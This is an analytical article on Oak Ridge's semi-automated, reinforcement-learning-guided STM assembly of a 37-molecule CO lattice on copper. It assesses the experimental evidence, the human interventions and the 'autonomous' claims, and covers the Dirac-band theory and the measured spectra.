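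The timing of the improvement leaves the same uncertainty. Narasimha and colleagues describe an "eventual" reduction in episode length. If offline training had already produced a good policy, episodes should have become shorter as soon as the agent took over. A delay could mean that the agent needed fine-tuning on the current tip, or that something else improved in the meantime.

The hand-written path rules also complicate the comparison. The code applies its remedies for a stuck molecule whatever settings the agent has chosen. If a remedy frees the molecule, the reward goes to the settings used on that move. The agent's state does not record which remedy was active, so the agent cannot tell a good choice of settings from a good choice of path. The team does not say whether the same rules, with the same limits, applied in both phases.

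Further experiments could separate these explanations:

| Possible reason for the shorter episodes | Experiment that would test it |
|---|---|
| The researchers' narrower ranges | Draw random settings from 10–30 millivolts and 70–90 nanoamperes |
| Learning from the first, fully random batch | Train a second agent without the researchers' extra data |
| Fine-tuning during the build | Run the trained agent with its weights frozen |
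| The path rules | Use identical rules in both phases, then switch them off in both |
| A change in the tip | Switch between random and learned settings from one episode to the next |

It would also help to know whether the agent adjusts its settings to each move. Narasimha and colleagues show which values it chose, but not how they varied with distance or angle. If the agent used nearly the same settings for long and short pulls, it had in effect found three good numbers, which a simpler search might also have found. Narasimha, Bulanadi and colleagues report that Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to choose the next settings to try, can find good STM imaging conditions in as few as 20 iterations. Moving molecules is harder than imaging them, because the results are noisier and each attempt can alter the tip. Still, this kind of search would be a stronger baseline than random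 settings.

The team also did not compare the agent with a person. Yang and colleagues say they developed the learning system to make construction faster and more precise. Testing the claim about speed would require an operator to build the same structure with the same tip, or at least to choose the settings for some of the episodes. Chen and colleagues came closer to such a comparison with their hand-tuned settings. Testing the claim about precision would also require a tolerance smaller than one copper spacing, because the score's current tolerance of 0.3 nanometres does not distinguish the right atom from its neighbours.

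Later accounts report no further trials and no success rate. The review by Narasimha, Bulanadi and colleagues, which appeared in July 2026 after the *ACS Nano* paper, describes the same sequence of offline training and fine-tuning. The laboratory's September announcement says that the model learned "the best combination" of settings, but the comparison supports only the claim that the learned settings worked better than random ones in one build.

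In a stronger test, the program could choose between random and learned settings by a coin toss at the start of each episode, so that changes in the tip would affect both about equally. If ten random episodes again took ten iterations each, and ten episodes with the agent averaged four, the test would take 140 iterations, or about four hours at the pace of the 37-molecule run.

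## The 25-hour construction run

The 37-molecule lattice is the largest structure in the Oak Ridge paper and the one whose electronic spectra the team measured. The software ran the same cycle of imaging, moving and checking as in the smaller builds, but with more molecules, closer spacing and a different tip.

Neighbouring molecules in the design are 6*a* apart, compared with 7*a* in the earlier unit cell. The number 37 fits a hexagon made of a central point and three rings around it (1 + 6 + 12 + 18). Such a hexagon would measure 36*a*, or about 9.1 nanometres, from corner to corner. It would contain 54 small triangles, each with a honeycomb site for the electrons at its centre.

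The closer spacing makes a misplaced molecule matter slightly more. A molecule that lands on a neighbouring copper atom is off by one *a*, which is 17 percent of the spacing in this lattice, compared with 14 percent in the unit cell.

### Retraining for a new tip

Because the tip was new, Narasimha and colleagues recorded more moves with it, added them to the training data and retrained the agent. They do not report how many moves they recorded, but at 100 seconds per move, every hundred would have taken nearly three hours. The laboratory says building the lattice took 25 hours, which probably does not include this preparation.

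The retraining suggests the team did not expect the old policy to work well with the new tip. They do not report trying the old policy, so it is unclear how much the retraining helped. An agent that kept its old weights and adapted during construction would have been a useful comparison, since adapting to a changing tip is one of the main reasons for using RL here.

### Calibrating lengths by hand

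An STM moves its tip with piezoelectric ceramics, which change length when the instrument applies a voltage. The control software uses a calibration factor to convert voltages into nanometres. If the factor is wrong, every distance on the screen is wrong by the same proportion.

The team first assumed that neighbouring copper atoms would appear 0.254 nanometres apart on the microscope's scale, their true spacing. They arranged one unit cell of the lattice by hand and found that the spacing appeared as 0.226 nanometres, 11 percent too small. They recalculated the targets with the corrected value and started the automated process "all over again", a phrase that suggests they had already begun a build with the uncorrected design.

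Narasimha and colleagues do not explain how they worked out the correction, but it is easy to work out from the crystal. CO molecules sit on copper atoms, so two molecules on the same copper axis must be a whole number of spacings apart. A pair separated by 6*a* is 1.52 nanometres apart but would have appeared 1.36 nanometres apart in these images.

Without the correction, the software would have sent molecules too far. It would have asked for a spacing of 1.524 nanometres on the microscope's scale, and the tip would have travelled

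1.524 × (0.254 / 0.226) ≈ 1.71 nanometres

or 6.74*a*. The error grows with distance from the centre. Along one copper axis, the targets would have been as follows:

| Ring | Intended distance from centre | Actual distance of target | Error | Nearest copper atom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6*a* | 6.74*a* | 0.19 nanometres | 7*a* |
| Second | 12*a* | 13.49*a* | 0.38 nanometres | 13*a* |
| Third | 18*a* | 20.23*a* | 0.57 nanometres | 20*a* |

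If each molecule settled on the copper atom nearest its target, the gaps along this axis would be 7*a*, 6*a* and 7*a* instead of 6*a* each. The lattice would be about 11 percent too wide and uneven, because the molecules can only occupy copper sites.

The mistake could not have shown up in the agent's score. The program measures both the molecule and its target on the same faulty scale, so the two can agree when both are in the wrong place. No point on the surface is more than about 0.15 nanometres from a copper atom, so with the 0.3-nanometre tolerance the team used for the earlier unit cell, every molecule in the stretched lattice could have earned the full 100 points.

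### Building in stages

The system built the lattice in several stages. The paper includes images from four points, the last showing the finished structure, and a graph of the reward over the entire build. Narasimha and colleagues do not describe a rise in reward like the one during construction of the earlier unit cell. Changes in the tip repeatedly interrupted progress.

The team also found that moves shorter than 0.5 nanometres (about twice the spacing between copper atoms) depended on the settings of the hand-written path rules, such as how far the tip may overshoot. A molecule that stops just short of its target needs a move of about this length. The team adjusted the rules when moves became less effective, so part of the final positioning depended on human tuning during the build as well as on the agent's choice of bias, setpoint and speed.

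The announcement describes the result as a "perfect" pattern. The paper's text does not give the number of molecules on exactly the right copper atoms or a tolerance for this lattice. A list of the 37 final positions, each rounded to the nearest copper site, would show how many were correct.

### Nine hundred iterations

The figures of about 900 iterations and 25 hours come from the announcement that AZoNano published. The text of the August 2025 preprint gives neither number. Adrien repeats the figure of about 900 operations and puts the time at more than 25 hours.

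The run took 900 iterations over 25 hours, an average of 100 seconds each. The 37 molecules needed an average of about 24 iterations and 40 minutes each. A total of 900 is not unusual for this kind of work, but most moves did not bring a molecule to its target. If every molecule had reached its target on the first attempt, the lattice would have taken 37 iterations, or about an hour.

The average of 24 iterations per molecule is also more than twice the ten-iteration limit for an episode. If that limit applied to this build and each molecule reached its target once, the 37 successful episodes would account for at most 370 iterations, leaving at least 530 spread over at least 53 unsuccessful episodes. Alternatively, some molecules may have reached their targets more than once because a later move disturbed them and the program had to put them back. Either way, the trained agent was far from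 placing molecules reliably within one episode.

This average is not directly comparable to the agent's performance in the earlier comparison with random settings, because the tip was different, the lattice was larger, and the 900 iterations include periods when the tip was working badly. A breakdown by stage would help separate these causes. If the number of iterations per molecule jumped before each tip repair and fell afterwards, the tip would be the main problem. If it rose steadily as the lattice filled up, crowding would be more likely.

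The announcement also says that each manipulation took "roughly one minute", which does not match the average of 100 seconds. At one minute each, 900 manipulations would take 15 hours, leaving ten of the 25 hours unexplained.

The minute seems likely to include at least some of the scanning. At the permitted speeds of 0.5 to 5 nanometres per second, pulling a molecule 5 nanometres takes between one and ten seconds, though lowering and raising the tip would add to this. Alternatively, the minute may cover only the manipulation, and scanning and processing the image may have taken another 40 seconds.

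The other possibility is that a complete iteration took about a minute and the remaining ten hours went on tip conditioning, adjustments to the path rules and other interruptions. In that case, the machine was moving and imaging molecules for only 60 percent of the run. Iterations may also have taken somewhat longer than a minute, which would explain part of the gap. At 80 seconds each, they would add up to 20 hours. A log with the start and end time of every iteration would settle the question and show whether faster scanning or a more stable tip would save more time.

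### What people did

People did much of the work before the automated build began, and they also stepped in during it:

| Task | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Clean the copper and add CO | People |
| Choose the pattern and spacing | People |
| Find the copper axes and calibrate lengths | People, using CO molecules as markers |
| Find molecules and match them to targets | Software |
| Choose bias, setpoint and speed | The learning agent |
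| Move molecules and scan again | Software |
| Correct for drift and free stuck molecules | Software, following rules that people wrote |
| Adjust the path rules during the build | People |
| Respond to a changed tip and condition it | A human operator |

The last task was the most disruptive. Narasimha and colleagues sometimes noticed that moves were becoming less effective, or that molecules repeatedly moved against the pull. They attribute this to changes in the tip apex. When this happened, an operator stopped the process, conditioned the tip and restarted the program.

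The reward graph marks where the program resumed after tip conditioning. The main text refers to these marks in the plural, but the caption mentions only one. The paper gives neither the number of interventions nor their length, so readers cannot calculate how long the system typically ran before it needed help. That interval would be more useful than the 25-hour total to a laboratory deciding whether to leave such a machine alone overnight.

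A failing tip can also distort what the agent learns. If a molecule moves away from its target, the agent receives a negative score for the settings it chose, even if those settings would have worked with a good tip. The agent was still learning during construction, so a run of such failures could have pushed it away from useful settings. Narasimha and colleagues do not say whether they removed these failures from the training data.

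Conditioning causes a related problem because it rearranges the tip's atoms. The team collected extra data and retrained the agent for the new tip at the start, but they describe only restarting the automated procedure after conditioning during the build. The agent presumably had to adapt to each repaired tip as it worked, which may account for some of the 900 iterations.

### "Autonomous" or "semi-automated"

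The announcement is inconsistent about how much the system did alone. It opens by claiming that the AI worked "without a human operator", later acknowledges that the process is semi-automated, and elsewhere calls the system "fully automated".

Narasimha and colleagues say that nobody had yet demonstrated fully automated construction of an artificial lattice with an STM, and they present their own work as semi-automated. They add that full autonomy would still require a robust procedure for conditioning the tip. Yet they also call the workflow and the manipulation of CO "autonomous".

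Some of the confusion comes from two meanings of "autonomous". Narasimha, Bulanadi and colleagues distinguish automated experiments, which follow a fixed sequence, from autonomous ones, which use AI to analyse results and change what happens next. The Oak Ridge agent adjusts its bias, setpoint and speed in response to results, so those choices are autonomous in this sense. But they also define an autonomous process as one that adapts "without human intervention", and the construction of the lattice as a whole does not meet that condition.

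The paper contradicts the more natural reading of the announcement's opening, that the machine ran unattended for a whole day. The opening could also mean only that nobody moved the molecules by hand during the 25 hours. That would be a real achievement, since an operator would otherwise have had to choose the settings and direct the tip hundreds of times. Adrien's wording, that the researchers handed a large part of the work to an automated system, is more accurate.

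The build is better described as semi-automated. The program made the routine decisions, but people prepared the experiment, responded when the tip failed and changed the path rules when progress slowed. A laboratory that adopted the system would therefore still need a skilled STM operator on call.

### What a single run can establish

One finished lattice is enough to show that the method can work. A program with a learned policy, helped by an operator who repaired the tip, placed 37 molecules closely enough to the design for the team to measure the lattice's electronic properties.

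This single run is weak evidence of how often the method would succeed. If a process works in its only attempt, any true success rate above 5 percent is consistent with the result at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The 37 molecules do not count as 37 independent trials, because they shared a surface, software and operator, and a damaged tip could affect many moves in a row. The team also does not report how many large builds it started and abandoned.

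A later project in China shows what kind of record would answer this question. Researchers at Shanxi University and several partner institutions built a robot that stacks thin flakes of graphene and other materials. The robot made about 100 structures of twisted double-layer graphene in about 200 hours, according to the Xinhua news agency report *我国科学家实现二维量子材料异质结“AI造”* (李, 2026). The team made 44 transfer attempts for graphene twisted to the "magic angle", at which it can superconduct. They measured sixteen devices at very low temperature, and nine showed superconducting behaviour.

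Stacking flakes is a different task from moving single molecules, so these figures do not show that one machine is better than the other. Nine of the 44 attempts produced superconducting devices, a yield of about 20 percent, or 56 percent if only the 16 measured devices are counted. The Oak Ridge paper reports one large lattice, so readers cannot calculate a comparable yield from it.

The run also does not show that the system is faster than an expert. Space Daily quotes Oliver Hofmann, a physicist who leads a project on AI-controlled molecule positioning, as saying that a person currently needs several minutes to position a molecule. At five minutes each, 37 molecules would take about three hours. But Hofmann was speaking generally about a method that uses an electrical impulse from the tip, so his figure may not apply to pulling CO across copper. The three-hour estimate also leaves out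 the breaks, mistakes and tip repairs of a long session.

A fair test would give an expert and the program the same pattern, the same microscope and tips in similar condition, and would measure the operator's working time separately from the total time. The program could take longer overall and still be worthwhile if it needed an hour of a person's attention while building by hand took a full day of it.

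The run also doesn't show whether the method would work with other molecules. The team trained the image model on images of CO and chose the ranges of bias, setpoint and speed for CO on copper. Some of the path rules depend on CO's tendency to sit directly above copper atoms. A different molecule would need new training images, new recorded moves and perhaps new rules.

Larger molecules would add another difficulty. CO stands upright on the copper, so the program needs to control only its position. Many other molecules lie flat and can point in different directions, so Hofmann's project aims to control orientation as well as location. The Oak Ridge agent receives five numbers describing each move, but none gives the molecule's orientation, and its reward depends only on distance. The team would have to change both the inputs and the reward to build with such molecules.

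## Theory: from a pattern of molecules to electronic properties, and back

Each CO molecule repels the electrons that move along the copper surface, so the electrons gather in the places farthest from any molecule. In a triangular lattice of molecules, these places are the centres of the triangles.

Half the triangles point up and half point down. The centre of each upward triangle has three nearest neighbours, which are the centres of the downward triangles across its sides. Sites with three evenly spaced neighbours form a honeycomb, like the carbon atoms in graphene. Ghaemi, Gopalakrishnan and Hughes (2012), in *Designer quantum spin Hall phase transition in molecular graphene*, describe the general rule that a periodic arrangement of repulsive molecules imposes its dual lattice, the pattern of gaps between the molecules, on the electrons.

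If neighbouring molecules are a distance *L* apart, neighbouring electron sites are *L*/√3 apart. At Oak Ridge's molecular spacing of 6*a*, the sites are 0.88 nanometres apart, about six times the distance between carbon atoms in graphene.

A honeycomb of molecules, which Adrien describes, would be a different structure. The largest gaps in a honeycomb are the centers of its hexagons, which form a triangular lattice, so the molecules and the electrons would swap patterns. Physics Today described the arrangement correctly in its note on the 2012 experiment that Oak Ridge copied. The confusion may come from the word "hexagonal", which crystallographers use for the triangular lattice. *The beauty is in the decoration* (von Oppen, 2013) and *Designer quantum states of matter created atom-by-atom* (Khajetoorians, Wegner and colleagues, 2019) both use it for the arrangement of the molecules, and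 readers who don't know the convention will picture a honeycomb.

If the 37 molecules form a hexagon with four on each side, 18 of its 54 electron sites, or a third, lie along the edge and have two neighbours instead of three. The usual theory, however, assumes an infinite lattice.

### Why two bands meet

*Engineered electronic states in atomically precise artificial lattices and graphene nanoribbons* (Yan and Liljeroth, 2019) explains the electronic properties with a tight-binding model. An electron on any site has energy ε and can hop to a neighbouring site with a strength *t*, which is also an energy. The simplest version of the model ignores hops beyond the nearest neighbours.

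The smallest repeating cell of a honeycomb has two sites, one from an upward triangle (A) and one from a downward triangle (B). In an endless lattice, an electron wave looks the same in every cell except for a phase, the point it has reached in its cycle. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the changes in phase between a cell and two of its neighbours. The three B sites around an A site then contribute

*f* = 1 + e^(*i*θ₁) + e^(*i*θ₂)

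and the amplitudes *A* and *B* of the wave on the two kinds of site must satisfy

*E* · *A* = ε · *A* − *t* · *f* · *B*

*E* · *B* = ε · *B* − *t* · *f*\* · *A*

where *f*\* is *f* with its phases reversed. These equations have two solutions for every pair of phases:

*E* = ε ± *t* × (size of *f*)

The plus sign gives the upper band and the minus sign the lower one. Three cases show the shape of the bands:

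| Phases of the three neighbours | Size of *f* | Energies |
|---|---|---|
| 0°, 0°, 0° | 3 | ε + 3*t* and ε − 3*t* |
| 0°, 0°, 180° | 1 | ε + *t* and ε − *t* |
| 0°, 120°, 240° | 0 | ε for both bands |

In the last case the three contributions cancel, and the bands meet at the Dirac point. Physicists call the momentum there K and the momentum in the middle row M.

Close to K, the size of *f* grows in proportion to the distance *q* from K, so the energy is approximately ε ± (√3/2) · *t* · *L* · *q*. The energy of an ordinary free electron instead grows with the square of its momentum. In relativity, the energy of a massless particle grows linearly with its momentum, so physicists call the electrons near K massless Dirac electrons, although the electrons themselves still have mass.

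The relation also explains why an STM should find a dip. The number of states within a distance *q* of K grows as *q*², and *q* is proportional to the distance in energy from the Dirac point. The number of states at each energy therefore falls linearly to zero at the Dirac point and rises linearly on the other side, forming a V. At ε ± *t* the bands are locally flat, so many states share nearly the same energy and the model gives a peak on each side of the V.

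All this depends on the A and B sites having the same energy. If their energies differ, the bands no longer touch and a gap equal to the difference opens. Placement errors matter because they can make these energies differ. If one molecule in a 6*a* lattice sits one copper spacing too far along a copper row, two of the six triangles that meet at that molecule shrink by a sixth, two grow by a sixth and two keep their area. Squeezing an electron into a smaller space raises its energy, so sites that should have equal energies no longer do. One such error would disturb the electrons locally and leave the rest of the lattice much as it was.

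### The lattice of 2012

Gomes, Manoharan and colleagues made this system, which they called molecular graphene, more than a decade before the Oak Ridge announcement. Their *Nature* paper describes a series of structures. The lattices contained hundreds of CO molecules, according to von Oppen, and spectra taken near the centre showed the roughly linear density of states that the theory requires.

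*Artificial graphene as a tunable Dirac material* (Polini, Guinea and colleagues, 2013), a review with two authors from the original team, gives the figures for the basic lattice. The spacing was 1.92 nanometres and the hopping strength *t* was 90 millielectronvolts (meV), about a thirtieth of its value in graphene. With these values, the formula above gives an electron speed of about 230 kilometres per second near the Dirac point, roughly a quarter of that in graphene. Hops to second-nearest sites had a strength of 16 meV. Including them makes the spectrum lopsided, with one peak about 106 meV from the Dirac point and the other about 74 meV.

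The spacing fits a step of seven copper atoms along one axis and one along the next, which gives √57 · *a*, or 1.92 nanometres, rather than a whole multiple of the copper spacing *a*. A builder can therefore choose from many more spacings than 6*a*, 7*a* and 8*a* by turning the pattern slightly against the copper rows.

A dip alone is modest evidence, because the tip or electron waves reflecting off the edges of a small island can also produce one. Gomes and colleagues tested the theory further by changing the pattern in ways for which it predicts distinct results.

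The team first varied the lattice spacing. The surface has nearly the same density of electrons whatever the pattern, so a wider lattice has more electrons per site and its Dirac point moves down in energy. By joining lattices with different spacings, they made p–n–p junctions, in which a region with more electrons lies between two with fewer. The transitions between regions were as narrow as one lattice spacing.

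The team also added defects. Some affected the A and B sites equally and others did not, and the electron patterns around the two kinds of defect had different rotational symmetry. Von Oppen notes that an STM can measure the A and B sites separately. This gave the team direct access to the two-part structure of the Dirac equation, which a single averaged spectrum would have hidden.

In another structure, extra CO molecules inside the hexagons made some hops twice as strong as others, in a repeating arrangement called a Kekulé pattern. There is then no momentum at which the three contributions to *f* cancel, so a gap should open, and the team found one. Polini and colleagues put the electrons' resulting mass at 0.1 ± 0.02 times that of an ordinary electron.

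The most elaborate test imitated a magnetic field. If the three hops around a site differ slightly in strength, their contributions still cancel, but at a slightly different momentum. When the distortion changes gradually across the lattice, the momentum shifts from place to place, much as it does for a charged particle in a magnetic field. The team distorted the lattice in three directions to imitate fields of up to 60 tesla. According to SLAC (2012), the laboratory where part of the team worked, this was more than 30 percent above the strongest continuous field anyone had produced by then. In a magnetic field, Dirac electrons collect at certain energies called Landau levels. The level at the Dirac energy should appear on only one of the two kinds of site, and the spectra showed a peak on one and a gap on the other.

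A bad tip or an edge effect could produce all these changes only by an unlikely coincidence. The Oak Ridge team measured only the undistorted lattice, so it relies on the earlier work to interpret its dip.

Density-functional calculations agree only partly with the tight-binding model. *Density-functional investigation of molecular graphene* (2014) modeled the electrons starting from the atoms and also found them in a honeycomb between the molecules, with Dirac properties that changed with the density of CO. But Khajetoorians and colleagues report that such calculations put the point where the bands meet at zero momentum (Γ) rather than at K, where it is in graphene. An ordinary STM spectrum cannot distinguish the two because it adds up states of all momenta.

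### A rough estimate of the Dirac energy

The tight-binding model leaves ε unknown, so it cannot give the voltage at which the dip should appear. An estimate can start instead from the free electrons of bare copper, whose energy at momentum *k* is

*E* = *E*₀ + ħ²*k*²/2*m*\*

Here *E*₀ is the lowest energy of the surface state, *m*\* is the electrons' effective mass, which accounts for the influence of the copper, and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. Energies are measured from the Fermi level, the highest energy that electrons occupy in the ground state, which corresponds to zero voltage in the STM.

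A lattice of molecules mixes waves whose momenta differ by certain fixed amounts. At K it mixes three waves of equal energy that travel 120 degrees apart, each with *k* = 4π/3*L*. For a weak repulsion of strength *V*_G, Ghaemi and colleagues find that one combination of the three waves peaks on the molecules and rises in energy by 2*V*_G. The other two combinations are weak at the molecules and fall in energy by *V*_G. They can be chosen so that one peaks in the upward triangles and the other in the downward ones. The two kinds of triangle are equivalent, so the two energies stay equal, and this shared energy is the Dirac point.

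Ignoring the repulsion altogether gives

*E*(Dirac) ≈ *E*₀ + (ħ²/2*m*\*) · (4π/3*L*)²

The results below are rough calculations, not published values. They use commonly quoted constants for Cu(111), *E*₀ = −0.45 electronvolts (eV) and *m*\* = 0.38 electron masses. For *L* = 6*a*, the second term is 0.76 eV, so the total is +0.31 eV. The last column gives the number of surface electrons available to each pair of sites, calculated from the same constants.

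| Spacing *L* | Estimated Dirac energy | Surface electrons per pair of sites |
|---|---|---|
| 6*a* (1.52 nanometres) | +0.31 eV | 1.4 |
| 7*a* (1.78 nanometres) | +0.11 eV | 2.0 |
| 1.92 nanometres | +0.03 eV | 2.3 |
| 8*a* (2.03 nanometres) | −0.02 eV | 2.6 |

The estimate agrees well with the 2012 lattice, which Polini and colleagues describe as "quasi-neutral", meaning its Dirac point was close to the Fermi level. However, this tests only one spacing, and counting electrons gives a somewhat different answer. Two electrons per pair of sites exactly fill the lower band, so by this count the neutral spacing is close to 7*a*. At 6*a*, the band is 0.6 electrons short of full, which corresponds to a Dirac point near +0.18 eV using the density of states of bare copper.

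The constants add to the uncertainty, since an effective mass of 0.41 would lower the 6*a* estimate to +0.25 eV. The neglected repulsion may matter less than it seems. Ghaemi and colleagues use a potential that averages to zero, but real molecules also raise the electrons' average energy. For obstacles much narrower than the gaps between them, this rise is also about *V*_G, and the two corrections nearly cancel. But this holds only for weak repulsion, and CO scatters surface electrons strongly.

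An error of 0.1 eV or more would therefore not be surprising. Narasimha and colleagues found their minimum at 80 millivolts, which is below both estimates for 6*a* and closer to the value for 7*a*.

In the free-electron picture, the hopping strength scales as 1/*L*², so the 2012 value of 90 meV becomes about 140 meV at 6*a*. The peaks on either side of the dip should then be roughly 0.14 eV from the Dirac point.

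### Lattices that nature seldom provides

Graphene already exists, so copying it mainly tests the method. People have also built patterns that are harder to find in ordinary crystals, such as the Lieb and kagome lattices. The Lieb lattice is a square grid with an extra site in the middle of each side, and the kagome lattice is a net of corner-sharing triangles. Yan and Liljeroth explain that both have Dirac points, as the honeycomb does, and a flat band, in which all states have the same energy whatever their momentum.

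A flat band comes from cancellation. Take one hexagon of the kagome lattice and give the wave on its six sites the values +1 and −1 in turn. Each site just outside touches two neighbouring sites of the hexagon, one positive and one negative, so the hops into it cancel:

−*t* · (+1) − *t* · (−1) = 0

The electron cannot leave the hexagon. Its energy is ε + 2*t*, the same as in every other hexagon of the lattice. Electrons that cannot move cannot lower their kinetic energy by spreading out, so even weak forces between them can determine their behavior. The material could become superconducting if the electrons attract each other, or magnetic if they repel.

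For the Lieb lattice, physicists confirmed the flat band by measuring each kind of site separately, because an average over both would have obscured the evidence. The spectrum at a corner site had two peaks, with a minimum between them at the Dirac energy. At a site in the middle of a side, the spectrum had a maximum at that energy.

Researchers have also used CO on copper to confine electrons to a Sierpiński triangle, a fractal made of triangles within triangles. They measured how the area the electrons occupied changed with the scale of measurement, and found a dimension close to the theoretical 1.58, between those of a line (1) and a plane (2). By 2019, people had also built a Penrose tiling, an imitation of boron nitride and a kagome lattice with alternating bonds, according to Yan and Liljeroth.

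Some of these patterns need more than a molecule in every gap. The gaps of a kagome lattice are the centres of its hexagons and triangles, which together form a finer triangular lattice, so single molecules at all of them would produce another honeycomb. To make a kagome lattice, the builder must put larger obstacles in the hexagons, such as clusters of molecules. A square pattern can only be approximated, because copper's triangular grid contains no perfect squares. Eight rows of atoms span 6.93*a*, almost the same as seven atomic spacings along a row.

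### Working backwards from a property

All the calculations so far start with a pattern and end with an electronic property. Inverse design goes the other way. For a single number, the estimate above is easy to reverse:

*L* = (4π/3) · √(ħ²/(2*m*\* · (*E* − *E*₀)))

To put the Dirac point at zero voltage, *L* should be 1.98 nanometres. Moving five copper steps along one axis and four along the next gives a spacing of √61 · *a*, which is also 1.98 nanometres. The design takes a minute, but the uncertainty in the estimate of *L* is much larger than the difference between this spacing and the next ones the copper allows.

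In 2012, the Stanford researchers did inverse design themselves, using equations that suited the problem. Guided by Francisco Guinea's theory, they calculated where graphene's carbon atoms would have to be for its electrons to behave as if in a chosen magnetic field. They then placed CO molecules to steer the electrons into those positions, as SLAC describes.

People at Oak Ridge chose both the property and the structure when they adopted the pattern from 2012. The agent's reward measured only distance, so the agent would have earned the same score for a pattern with no Dirac point.

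An automated designer would need a numerical target, such as a whole density-of-states curve, and a fast way to calculate that curve for any proposed pattern. The tight-binding and free-electron models take little computing but leave out details of the copper and the CO. A calculation that starts from the individual atoms includes more of those details but takes far more computing, because the copper beneath the 37-molecule hexagon has about a thousand atoms in each layer.

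The program must then search for a suitable pattern, but there are roughly 10⁶⁷ ways to put 37 identical molecules on a thousand copper sites, so it can test only a tiny fraction. Considering only symmetric patterns removes most of the possibilities, but it also excludes irregular designs that might work better. There may also be more than one solution. Mathematicians have known since the 1990s that two drums of different shapes can have the same set of frequencies, and different patterns of molecules can likewise give electron waves on a surface the same spectrum. The designer could then choose a pattern that needs fewer molecules or tolerates a misplaced one. This choice would matter a great deal because the machine needed an average of 24 iterations per molecule.

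Narasimha and colleagues suggest genetic algorithms, which repeatedly combine and alter the best designs so far, or generative models trained on large numbers of calculations. They cite *Electronic Structure Guided Inverse Design Using Generative Models* by Jia, Ganesh and Fung (2025), whose model generates crystal structures to match a chosen density of states. Ganesh also co-wrote the microscope paper.

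*ORNL neural network study harnesses made-to-order design to pair properties to materials*, an undated Oak Ridge news item, describes earlier work on an invertible neural network that selects materials for properties such as flexibility or heat resistance. Such a network can go from material to property or from property to material.

More recent work has focused on efficiency. *AI designs new materials with fewer calculations* (Papageorgiou, 2026) describes MatInvent, a system from the Swiss university EPFL that learns to generate materials with specified properties from fewer computationally demanding calculations and less labelled data. *AI helps design new materials that work in the real world* (Winn, 2026) describes CrysVCD, which MIT researchers built to help ensure that generated materials are stable and practical, which avoids the work of screening out unusable designs.

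A search for antiferromagnets, materials whose atomic magnets point in opposing directions and cancel, shows why screening is needed. Osama (2026) reports in *AI Uses Crystal Symmetry to Find New Antiferromagnets for Spintronics* that the search began with 110,000 generated structures. Eighty were suitable candidates. Calculations confirmed four of those as stable, or one in every 27,500 structures generated, before anyone had tried to make them.

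Patterns of CO should be easier in this respect. A new crystal has to hold together by itself, but at 10 kelvin a CO molecule stays on whichever copper atom the tip leaves it on, provided its neighbours are not too close, so almost any well-spaced pattern can be built. However, these models were trained on crystals and cannot simply switch to designing patterns of molecules on copper. Someone would have to create the training examples, probably by running a model that needs little computing power on many thousands of patterns and checking a few with more accurate calculations. STM spectra of finished lattices could then be used to correct the model, and a machine that builds without much supervision would be most valuable for this step.

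### Kagome lattices and topological qubits

Narasimha and colleagues hope to build kagome lattices and use the STM tip to control how many electrons occupy their states. The group has begun the first part, reporting a kagome structure in March 2026. It is doubtful that copper will show the most interesting effects. The superconductivity or magnetism expected of a flat band depends on forces between electrons, which the copper beneath the surface screens. According to Polini and colleagues, the repulsion between two electrons on the same site in the 2012 lattice is only about half the hopping strength. They suggest using larger lattices to weaken the hopping, or surfaces with less screening.

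Topological qubits are much further off. A qubit is the basic unit of a quantum computer, and a topological one would store information in states shared between distant points, so that a disturbance at one point could not easily destroy the information. Narasimha and colleagues propose building them by replacing CO with magnetic atoms and copper with a superconductor such as niobium. Little of the trained system would carry over, because it would have to move different particles on a different surface.

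Ghaemi and colleagues proposed another route to topological states, which keeps the CO but puts the same triangular lattice on a heavier metal, where an electron's spin interacts more strongly with its motion. The lattice could then become a topological insulator, which conducts along its edges but not through its interior. Their own figures show that this is hard. They put the controlling parameter at about 0.02 for gold, which is probably too small, and above 0.2 for some bismuth compounds. They also assumed that the molecules were only about 0.3 nanometres apart. The parameter is inversely proportional to the spacing, so at Oak Ridge's 1.5 nanometres it would be a fifth as large.

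*Topological property of graphene with triangular array of nanoholes* (May 2026) avoids the change of metal. It proposes a flake of artificial graphene with a regular set of holes, made from 306 CO molecules on ordinary Cu(111). The paper specifies the molecules' positions and argues that the flake is ready for an experimental test, because an earlier experiment used as many as 522 molecules. People worked out this pattern from theory, and an automated microscope could start from their list of positions, just as the Oak Ridge system started from the 2012 pattern.

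## What the measured spectra show

To look for the predicted shortage of states at the Dirac energy, the operator holds the tip over one point at a fixed height and sweeps the voltage. At positive voltages, electrons tunnel from the tip into empty states above the copper's Fermi level, and raising the voltage makes more of these states available. The current rises faster at energies with more states, so its slope, dI/dV, is a rough measure of the number of states at each energy.

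To measure the slope with little noise, the Oak Ridge team added a 10-millivolt oscillation to the voltage, at 743 cycles per second, and used a lock-in amplifier to pick out the part of the current that oscillated at the same rate. The oscillation blurs the spectrum by roughly 20 millivolts, and the temperature of 9.7 kelvin adds about 3 more. A 10-millivolt gap at the Dirac point would therefore look the same as two bands that touch.

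### Dividing by bare copper

The slope also depends on the tip. Hammar, Berggren and Fransson (2013), in *Molecular graphene under the eye of scattering theory*, write it as a product:

dI/dV ∝ *n*(tip) × *N*(surface)

where *n* and *N* are the densities of states of the tip and of the surface beneath it. The tip's density is usually featureless, but a tip that has dragged molecules for a day may not be so simple. Narasimha and colleagues therefore divided each lattice spectrum by one from bare copper. If the tip is the same in both, *n*(tip) cancels and leaves the ratio *N*(lattice)/*N*(copper).

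Dividing by the copper spectrum can create false features. A peak in the copper spectrum would become a dip in the ratio, though readers can check for this because the team also published the copper spectrum. A change in the tip apex between the two measurements would also leave a false feature. The apex changed repeatedly during construction, and the paper does not report how much time passed between the two measurements.

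The depth of a dip is also hard to interpret because electrons from deep inside the copper contribute to the current. Suppose that at some voltage those electrons supply half of the signal on bare copper and the surface state supplies the other half. If the lattice removed every surface-state electron at that energy, the ratio would fall only to 0.5.

### The dip, the shoulder and the maps

Near the centre of the lattice, the normalised spectra have a minimum at about 80 millivolts, which Narasimha and colleagues identify as the Dirac point. The spectra also have shoulder-like features, which the team assigns to M, where theory predicts a peak. The team then took a row of spectra across the whole width of the lattice and found the minimum at a consistent energy throughout.

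For each of the two maps, the tip scanned at a constant height and a fixed voltage. The lattice had reduced intensity at 80 millivolts and enhanced intensity at 250 millivolts, the energy the team gives for M. The maps agree with the spectra, as expected, because both record the same quantity at these voltages. The maps also show how far the effect extends. The reversal between the two voltages helps to rule out a simple effect of the molecules' shape, which would be much the same at both.

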